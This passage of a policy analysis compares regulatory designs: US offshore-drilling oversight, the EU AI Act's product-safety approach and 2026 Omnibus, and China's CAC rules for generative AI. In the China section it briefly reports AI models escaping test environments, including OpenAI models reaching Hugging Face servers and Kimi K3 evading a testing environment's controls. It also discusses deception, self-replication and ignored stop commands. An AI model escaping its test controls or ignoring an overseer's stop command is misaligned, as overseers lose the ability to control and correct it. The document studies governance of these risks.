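The conflict between promoting drilling and policing it was more serious, because one division did both and its staff worked closely together. Carrigan accepts this, but theories of competing goals do not explain why leasing won out over regulation, and he attributes that to politics. A 1995 law cut royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and a 2006 law ordered the service to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year. Among congressional hearings at which the service's staff testified, 21 gave serious attention to offshore regulation in its first thirteen years, but only one did in the next fifteen. Public opinion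 moved the same way. In Gallup's polls, people favored the environment over economic growth by nearly four to one in 1991, but slightly favored growth by early 2010. As with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, outside pressure shaped how officials used their mandate, though here it weakened enforcement.

This argument is convincing about revenue but less so about leasing. A regulator with no leases to sell would have faced the same Congress, but its managers would not have had to meet the sales deadline themselves. Carrigan grants that separation can help if it shields officials from such pressure, but he doubts it would have shielded them much.

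### Do agencies with several purposes perform worse?

Carrigan also compared 144 federal agencies, using scores from the White House budget office. Between 2002 and 2008 the office scored almost every federal programme from 0 to 100 on how well it met its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores within each agency and grouped the agencies by whether they regulated, did other work such as paying grants, or did both.

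| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Other work only | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that did both scored about nine points below the rest, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real difference. The gap remained after Carrigan accounted for funding and political leaning, and also when he compared agencies only within the same department. These results support the popular belief that combined agencies do worse.

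There is less evidence for the popular explanation that officials sacrificed regulation to their other work. If they had, the other work should have gone better, but the combined agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. Confusion about priorities doesn't fully explain the gap either, because combined agencies still did worse after Carrigan accounted for how many employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals. He suggests that many of these agencies hold both functions because the tasks depend on each other, and that work needing so much coordination is difficult however the agencies are organised.

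Only eleven agencies in the data did nothing but regulate. The scores came from the Bush White House and were higher for agencies with a conservative reputation. Most importantly, the data cannot show how a combined agency would have performed after a split, and they measure whether agencies met their goals, not whether they prevented disasters.

In his 2018 article, Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes did perform worse, but largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. An agency that subsidises a factory and can also close it has an ongoing conflict, whereas one that inspects factories and runs a flood-insurance scheme may have none.

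### The costs of a split

The 2010 reform of offshore drilling separated leasing from regulation, as they had largely been before 1982. Carrigan warned that the old disputes might return, and Salazar said in his own plan that the new bodies would need to coordinate closely. Divisions within an agency cause similar problems. When companies corrected their production figures, the service's offshore staff did not pass the corrections to the royalty staff, who might discover an underpayment only years later.

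In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) review the research and conclude that every design involves a trade-off of this kind. Combining missions lets staff share information but blurs their goals. They also find that features managers control, such as employees' professional backgrounds and the distance between offices, can reinforce or undo what legislators intended. Leaders who put one goal first may settle the confusion by neglecting the other.

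Banking gives another reason to doubt that structure decides the outcome. After the financial crisis, Congress moved consumer protection out of the Federal Reserve's ordinary work and into a new bureau because it believed bank supervisors had neglected it. But *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, which draws on the annual reports of three federal bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006, reports that the priority of consumer rules rose and fell with politics, financial crises and the agencies' own histories. A shift in purpose observed in one decade may therefore have reversed by the next.

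### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Most writers who look for precedents in this history have focused on nuclear weapons and arms control. Domestic safety regulation is only one of four themes in the 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful because it doesn't fit, since we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

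Carrigan's finding about agencies that must both support and restrain the same industry is the one most likely to apply to AI. Governments often say they aim both to grow the AI industry and to prevent harm, and a ministry that promoted AI developers while inspecting them would be in the position of the old Atomic Energy Commission. A product inspectorate or a bank supervisor has less reason to please AI developers, although its staff may not know what to look for. On this evidence, the choice between an old agency and a new one, which Americans were debating again for AI in 2026, matters less than whether the chosen agency must also help the companies and whether it receives money and political support for the new work.

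The comparison between offshore drilling and AI is weakest on safety records. Offshore regulators had decades of spill figures and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 but only 10,000 between 1992 and 1997, which encouraged officials to trust the established companies. The Deepwater Horizon well then released many times the 1965–1970 total. There is no comparable series of accidents for loss of control over AI, so an agency's success cannot be judged by results, and a decade without accidents would prove little.

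Expertise is also distributed differently in AI than it was in nuclear power. The atomic commission could draw on the government's own laboratories and weapons programme. Deep-water drilling is closer to AI, because neither the regulator nor the companies knew how to do it safely when it began. The Minerals Management Service joined a research project with 16 oil companies and 40 suppliers and developed its standards with them. Cooperation was sensible given how little both sides knew, but it meant that the regulator learned about the danger largely from the firms that wanted to drill. AI developers have the models and employ most of the people who understand them, and putting safety in a separate agency would not change that.

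The purpose of the safety duty was also clear in the older cases. Everyone agreed that a meltdown, a blowout or a drowned crew was a failure, so agencies could neglect the duty but could hardly reinterpret it. Agencies could do either with a duty about AI safety, because people disagree about what the phrase covers.

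## Europe writes AI into product-safety law, 2018–2026

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, takes most of its procedures from rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Other governments have added AI duties to existing offices one at a time, while the EU passed a whole law about AI that uses an inspection system already running in 27 countries.

### How European product law works

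Until 1985, European legislators tried to agree on detailed technical specifications for each kind of product, which could take many years. That year governments adopted a "New Approach", under which legislators set only the essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child, and engineers in private standards bodies work out how to meet them. The EU revised the system in 2008 and called it the New Legislative Framework.

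The manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration that the product meets the law and puts the letters "CE" on it, so the mark is a company's promise and not a government licence. Manufacturers usually rely on harmonised standards, which three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following these standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a product that follows one meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

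For more dangerous products, the manufacturer must also hire a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has approved. Notified bodies are often private companies. Once goods are on sale, national market surveillance authorities test samples, follow up complaints and can order a recall.

The system has failed badly at least once. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. French inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the law of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices themselves. A new medical-device law that year introduced unannounced audits. The case is relevant to AI because a check on a company's procedures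 can miss what it sells.

### Why the Commission chose it

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and promised to examine whether EU safety and liability law suited the technology. Its February 2020 white paper raised several concerns about product-safety law. The law covered goods but generally not services, so it might not apply to AI that firms deliver online. It focused on risks present when a product went on sale, but software changes afterwards. It also made the producer responsible, though another firm might add the AI later.

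The Commission nevertheless built its proposal of 21 April 2021 on product-safety law. It had considered a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and mandatory requirements for every AI system. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, it gave mainly practical reasons. Products containing AI already went through safety checks, so adding AI requirements to those checks would avoid duplication, and member states could build on their existing authorities. The EU's legal powers probably mattered too, because the EU has broad authority to harmonise rules for its single market but no comparable general authority to legislate on fundamental rights.

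Legislators left the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices in force and added AI requirements alongside them. This is layering, as Mahoney and Thelen's table would predict. Reopening those laws one by one would have given every affected industry and ministry a new chance to block changes.

Legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models before the Act was final. The final Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk" in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a listed product law that requires an outside check. The second is when its use appears on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control.

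Most of the listed uses had no product law of their own, so the Commission extended the method to them. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to assess itself, declare that it conforms and apply a CE mark, much as a toy maker does. The Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. That was true in 2021, but self-assessment means that the systems least like ordinary goods get the lightest outside check.

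### One product, from classification to incident report

Suppose a company develops software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. It first states the software's intended purpose, which is to help radiologists find cancer. Under the 2017 medical-device law, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs a notified body's approval. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

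Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, the company must then run a risk-management process, use training data that represent the patients concerned, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, explain the software's limits to hospitals, let a person oversee and interrupt the software, and make it suitably accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. Where harmonised standards exist, following them is the easiest way to show compliance.

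A notified body checks the AI requirements and the medical-device requirements in a single procedure. If the software passes, the company signs its declaration and applies the CE mark. The company must then follow a plan for monitoring how the software performs in hospitals.

Article 73 requires providers, the Act's term for firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The medical-device law already had reporting limits of 15, ten and two days.

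For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report only breaches of rights, so that they do not have to report physical harm twice. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners, the software starts to miss tumours, and a patient dies. The company reports the death under the medical-device law. If it finds instead that the software misses more cancers in women than in men, and that this breaks EU discrimination law, it must report under Article 73.

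Providers of other high-risk systems must also report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but only after the harm has happened. Gomez and colleagues compared the EU's incident rules with California's. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, they found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count, and no means of escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to stop a high-risk system. If the system ignored the command but no such harm resulted, Article 73 would not require the provider to report it.

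### Finished goods, private committees

The rules fit this example well because tumour-marking software resembles a conventional product, with one maker, a stated use and identifiable versions. A general chatbot has no such fixed use. A patient can show it the same scan, but unless its developer presents it as a diagnostic tool, it will generally not be a medical device, so this route will not make it high-risk. If doctors and patients come to rely on general assistants, the Act will cover a shrinking share of medical AI even if its text stays the same, which is drift in the technical sense.

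Legislators adapted the idea of a finished product in one respect, to allow for software that keeps learning. If a provider describes planned changes in advance, the software needs a new assessment only when it changes substantially in ways the provider did not describe.

Standards committees consist largely of experts whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. This matters more for deciding how unequally a hiring tool may perform across groups than for setting the strength of a lift cable. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that laws like the AI Act may demand fairness assessments without specifying methods, benchmarks or tools. The committees writing the standards then have to make these choices, which legislators avoided.

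Standards are not entirely private. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several of them, including some on toy safety. Consumers also have some say in how standards are written. ANEC, a European consumer body for standards, helped write the first AI standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

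Outsiders still find it hard to follow how the EU's AI standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness. During her inquiry she had questioned the Commission about its role, the transparency of the process and who could take part. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can therefore reject a standard at the end, but the committees will have settled most of the detail by then.

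### Can product law protect rights?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known early criticism of the design in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make the important decisions, and that product inspectors would have to judge matters far from their usual work, such as manipulative software and automated welfare decisions. The draft gave people harmed by a system no right to complain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned that a single European rulebook could prevent member states from adopting stricter rules of their own.

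In a 2023 working paper, Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit called the Act a medley of product safety and fundamental rights, and objected to combining the two. Engineers can often measure a physical hazard and agree on a tolerable level, but judges weigh a right against other interests in each case, and a system that treats most people fairly may still wrong one of them. A CE mark could therefore give false reassurance that a system respects rights when no test had established this.

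Defenders reply that the Act does not replace data-protection or discrimination law, so a person whom a certified system treats unfairly can still go to court. They add that product checks happen before sale, while a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and that product law had begun to protect interests other than physical safety. Since August 2025, for example, makers of many internet-connected radio devices have had to safeguard personal data and privacy to sell them in the EU.

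During negotiations, Parliament and the governments addressed part of the criticism by giving people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and by requiring public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on rights before using them. The Commission has now drafted a template for that assessment with the EU's rights agency (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The duty to do the assessment begins on 2 December 2027, and users must send their results to the market surveillance authority.

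The additions improve the Act, but they send rights questions through the same inspectors whose expertise critics doubted. A 2026 amendment increased the reliance on those inspectors. The Act, like the 2021 proposal, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights see documentation about high-risk systems. Under the amendment, they must request it from the market surveillance authority instead of the company, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. Whether the arrangement works will depend on how many inspectors know something about rights, and requiring that expertise by law does not ensure that authorities will have it.

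### Late standards and the 2026 Omnibus

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the committees missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management systems for organisations that provide AI. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its decision on the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

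All the other requested standards were still in development in October. The one that exists covers how a firm organises its work, including its procedures for risk management, human oversight and data quality, but does not specify how accurate or robust a particular system has to be. The breast-implant case showed that good procedures on paper are weaker evidence than a test of the product.

Without standards, companies had to interpret the requirements themselves, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those requirements. Parliament and the member states agreed to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

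| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under machinery law |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

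The EU often delayed product rules in this way before AI. It postponed the privacy rules for radio devices by a year because the standards were late, and in 2023 it extended the transition to the new medical-device law, partly because there were too few notified bodies. Capoccia's work on timing raises the question of who benefits when a technical committee sets the pace. Companies that wanted more time benefited, but the same thing has happened often enough with ordinary goods that there is no need to assume anyone planned it. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to shorten the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants clearer deadlines and a back-up option, "common specifications", for when standards are not ready.

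The Omnibus also changed the substance of the high-risk rules. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify. A component still counts as a safety component, however, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The narrower wording therefore matters most for borderline components, which providers previously could not classify with confidence.

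In 2026 the European Union went further with machinery, moving it to the group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which the AI Act applies mainly through their own sectoral laws. Until then, a maker of industrial robots with AI safety components faced both the machinery law and the AI Act. The Commission must write the AI requirements, including those on incident reports, into the machinery law by August 2028. In the theory's terms, a duty that legislators had added alongside the old rules is moving into them.

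Such a move could change the duty's purpose. The Omnibus calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which covers health, safety and fundamental rights. But it requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements", the only kind in the relevant part of the machinery law. The requirement for human control will fit easily into those terms, but requirements on biased data will be hard to express that way. If the Commission's final text leaves out rights, the duty's purpose will have shifted, though only slightly, since few industrial robots make decisions about people's rights.

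Other product laws could follow by a slower route. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can relax AI Act requirements because a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus left medical devices under the AI Act, but a separate revision of the medical-device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would treat them as the Omnibus treats machinery.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the reform did too little. Raposo writes that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that legislators have mainly bought time. The European Parliament's press notice on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), described the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the main provisions. Both descriptions are broadly compatible with the text, which kept nearly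 all the requirements but made them apply later and to somewhat fewer systems. The clearest addition to the Act's purposes was the ban on sexual images, which concerns content and child protection.

Catastrophic risk had little place in these rules from the start. The 2021 proposal was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to encourage the use of AI in a single market. The high-risk chapter has kept those aims, so its omission of mass harm is not a change of purpose by the test in the opening section. The human oversight requirement comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it depends on an operator who can see what a system is doing. Legislators covered the more capable models in a separate chapter.

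### The inspectors

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. By default, the authority that already inspects a regulated product also oversees the AI in it, so the medical-device regulator oversees the tumour software. Governments had more choice over who would oversee the listed uses. Ireland named fifteen existing bodies in September 2025, among them its central bank, its health-products regulator and its workplace relations commission. Italy divided the work between its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency. Spain, the main exception to this reliance on existing bodies, had set up a new agency in 2023, before the Act was final.

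The Act requires these bodies to have permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards, and product inspectorates seldom employ such people. In 2021 the Commission estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time employees, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered far too optimistic. An authority at the lower end could process the reports it received but could hardly examine many systems on its own initiative.

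Notified bodies face a similar shortage of expertise. The Omnibus lets bodies that already check medical devices and other products also assess AI, if they have passed a review of their independence and competence. They must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also creates a list of codes stating which kinds of AI each body may assess, including "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. No harmonised standard exists for testing agents, and getting the code will be easier than learning to test them.

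The high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so they have not been enforced. National authorities can already act against prohibited practices, and according to Uuk, member states compared their experiences of market surveillance and of those prohibitions at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November 2026. The duty to report in Article 73 seems to bind nobody for now. Its general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

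Some systems will stay outside the AI Act for longer, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules begin can keep selling identical units without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This concession is reasonable for lift manufacturers, but it may give software makers a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Tumour software launched before August 2028 and sold to private clinics could remain outside the Act until its design changes significantly, though medical-device inspectors could still take action against it under the 2017 law.

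## China adds AI duties to internet content control, 2021–2026

China gave most of its AI duties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which decides what people may publish and read online. Since 2021 the CAC has written or led most of the country's binding rules on AI. Its officials already had a firm idea of what they were meant to prevent, so the case is a good test of whether an agency's old purpose crowds out a newer concern such as loss of control over AI.

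### The regulator and its tools

The State Council, China's cabinet, created the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in 2011 to coordinate control of online information, and in 2014 gave it authority over internet content nationwide. The CAC has since taken on cybersecurity and personal data. Its staff also serve, under a second name, as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so they carry out Party policy as well as state law.

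The CAC exercises much of its power before anything goes wrong. Under a 2018 rule, companies must assess the security of any online service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" before launch and report the results. This covers forums, chat groups, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could move people to act. Companies must also file many services with the CAC. Filing works much like licensing, because a company that needs a filing number cannot lawfully offer the service without one.

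Officials can summon a company's managers and tell them what to fix without going to court or imposing a formal penalty. In March 2021 the CAC and the police ministry summoned eleven companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, about voice-chat services and deepfake apps that had skipped the security assessment. China had no separate regulation on deepfakes yet, so officials relied on a rule written mainly for online discussion. In the theory's terms, this was a small conversion. The CAC also runs periodic clean-up campaigns, in which platforms delete posts and close accounts in bulk.

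### New rules with old definitions

From 2022 the CAC wrote new rules, usually with other ministries, instead of relying on reinterpretation. The first, in force from March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news stories a person sees. Providers had to promote "mainstream values", but also had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, stop charging customers different prices based on their habits, and protect delivery workers from unreasonable schedules. Services that could influence public opinion had to file their algorithms within ten working days of launch.

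Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or AI-altered text, images, sound and video, followed in January 2023. Providers had to verify users' identities, check what users typed and what the system produced, label content that could mislead the public, and make sure anyone whose face or voice a user edited had consented.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate, and it set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires developers only to take effective measures to improve the data, refers to existing laws for most penalties, and exempts AI that an organisation does not offer to the public in China. Six other bodies signed it,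 including the planning, technology and industry ministries, whose work includes promoting AI companies. Their involvement probably helps explain why the rules were softened.

Providers that discover illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example, with more training), and report it to the authorities. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files.

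This sequence is mostly layering, not the conversion that Mahoney and Thelen's table predicted. One explanation is that the vetoes were held inside the government, by other ministries that could bargain over a text. Another is that regulators can give thousands of companies the same instructions through a published rule, but not through a series of private talks. The new rules also borrowed heavily from the old ones. The 2018 phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation determined which algorithms companies had to file from 2022 and which generative AI services they had to file from 2023.

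### How a chatbot gets approved

A company that wants to launch a chatbot applies through the CAC's office in its province and submits a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, specifies what to test. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the AI developer Zhipu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. A national standard based on it replaced it in November 2025, but the 2024 document shows the design clearly.

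The company first checks its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is "illegal and unhealthy information", it must not use that source. An earlier CAC regulation on online content defines this information, listing eleven illegal and nine unhealthy types. The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update monthly. Then it runs the tests below.

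| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, checked separately by people, keywords and a classifier | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
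| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than blocking them.

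The standard lists 31 risks and classes eight of them as violations of "socialist core values". Three of those eight are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the state's image, and promoting separatism or undermining social stability. The other five include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information", a category officials can stretch to cover political speech. Of the remaining risks, nine concern discrimination and five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement. Seven concern harm to individuals, including loss of privacy, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

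So most of the list is not about politics, and much of it would look familiar to a European regulator. But the testing requirements give more weight to core values and discrimination. Each core-values risk should have at least 200 keywords, and each discrimination risk at least 100. Each risk under these two headings also needs at least 50 test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others, and the bank of questions to refuse only has to cover these two headings.

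The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report, and officials then make their own checks. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on an already filed model had gone through a simpler registration with a local office. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. At the end of June there had been 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to TMTPost's *988 Generative AI Services Filed as of June 30* (2026), so registrations are growing faster.

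The CAC backs up filing with enforcement campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month drive against the misuse of AI. In the first phase it acted against 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products, and had 960,000 items removed. That phase targeted unfiled services, face-swapping tools and missing labels, and the second targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and harm to minors. Nearly all of this falls under content and child protection, one of the seven purposes listed in the opening section. These campaigns are better evidence than filing of what officials consider worth pursuing, because filing is a one-off check that a company largely carries out itself.

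### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and the Ministry of State Security. The 2024 standard uses "security" in its own English title, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because the document is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

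An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection from a faulty medical chatbot, a cyberattack, a threat to Party rule, or a model that escapes control. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Some Chinese documents on AI *anquan* do discuss catastrophic risk, and a reader who took the word to mean only censorship would miss them, but counting every such document as one about catastrophic risk would greatly overestimate the attention that risk receives.

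### Loss of control, mostly without penalties

The 2024 testing standard already addressed catastrophic risk in one sentence of its general provisions. Under that sentence, companies should be careful with AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the sentence is in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention deception or self-replication, and a company can complete every test without looking for either.

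The tests would be a poor fit in any case. A pass mark of 90% makes sense for offensive answers, because each one does limited harm, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. The tests also examine what a model writes, but an agent could copy itself to another server without writing anything objectionable. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round the controls of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, an ability the question banks would not have revealed.

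The fullest Chinese statements on loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee publishes under the CAC's guidance. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the first version, published in September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 revision added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

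A third version appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) describes updated risk categories and the same basic structure. The new version puts more weight on matching precautions to risk, and one expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In China National Radio's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Aspects* (2026), an official from the CAC's data and technology centre admitted that routine testing was still missing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. These are serious cybersecurity gaps, but the official did not mention tests for deception or self-replication.

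The framework creates no legal duties. Under China's law on administrative penalties, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, and a standards committee can issue none of these. The same limit applies to the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026, under which developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and leave the final decision with users. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. They are more specific than the framework, and officials can summon companies to press them to comply, but an agency would need another legal text to fine a developer.

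The most obvious place for such a penalty is the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. The legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and added the first article on AI in a Chinese national cybersecurity statute. In that article, the state promises to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article puts no duty on any company. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the gravest cybersecurity failures, such as those that disable critical infrastructure. A company whose AI agent caused such damage might face that fine, but only if the company had also breached one of the law's ordinary cybersecurity duties.

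The filing requirement also does not cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, because it depends on whether a service could influence the public, not on how capable the model is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Interim Measures would not cover a comparable test inside a Chinese company, though ordinary law on hacking and network security would still apply.

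### Has content control crowded out catastrophic risk?

The CAC did not crowd out catastrophic risk in the sense of dropping earlier work on it. The binding rules were about content, individual rights and industry growth from the beginning, so their purpose has not shifted by the test in the opening section. Attention to loss of control has increased since 2024, and the CAC, which is also responsible for censorship, has guided much of the work. The cybersecurity duties it later took on probably helped, because an AI system escaping its controls is more like an intrusion than banned speech.

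A weaker claim is better supported, that content control determines which risks become enforceable. The CAC could turn a concern about subversive speech into a test within months because it already had the definitions, keywords and staff. It has published warnings about self-replicating AI for two years but has not yet required a test for it. Part of the reason is technical, since nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will resist control. That explanation is weaker for biological weapons, because a committee that can require 50 questions on separatism could also require 50 on pathogens.

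Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offered a more hopeful view of this regulatory system in 2023. He argued that information control was the main motive for the early rules, but that officials were building tools, such as the algorithm registry, that they could reuse for other purposes. His argument has held up on the administrative side, since officials have extended the filing system from recommendation feeds to chatbots and human-like companions, but they have not yet extended it to catastrophic risk.

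### Statements from the top, and how analysts read them

The rhetoric became much stronger in 2026. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, compared OpenAI's models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) took the risk seriously and reported expert opinion on both sides, but blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

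The journal itself went further on 16 November. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay calls for safety red lines, keeping AI under human control, and room for industry to experiment. It sets no threshold, deadline or duty for any company.

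According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also notes the rival reading that the essay gives the journal's own view and does not signal a change of policy, and adds that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The essay's passage on survival was not a slip, because the editors reprinted it eleven days later on *Qiushi*'s website as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Repetition in a Party journal shows that the subject is acceptable, but it does not commit the CAC to doing anything.

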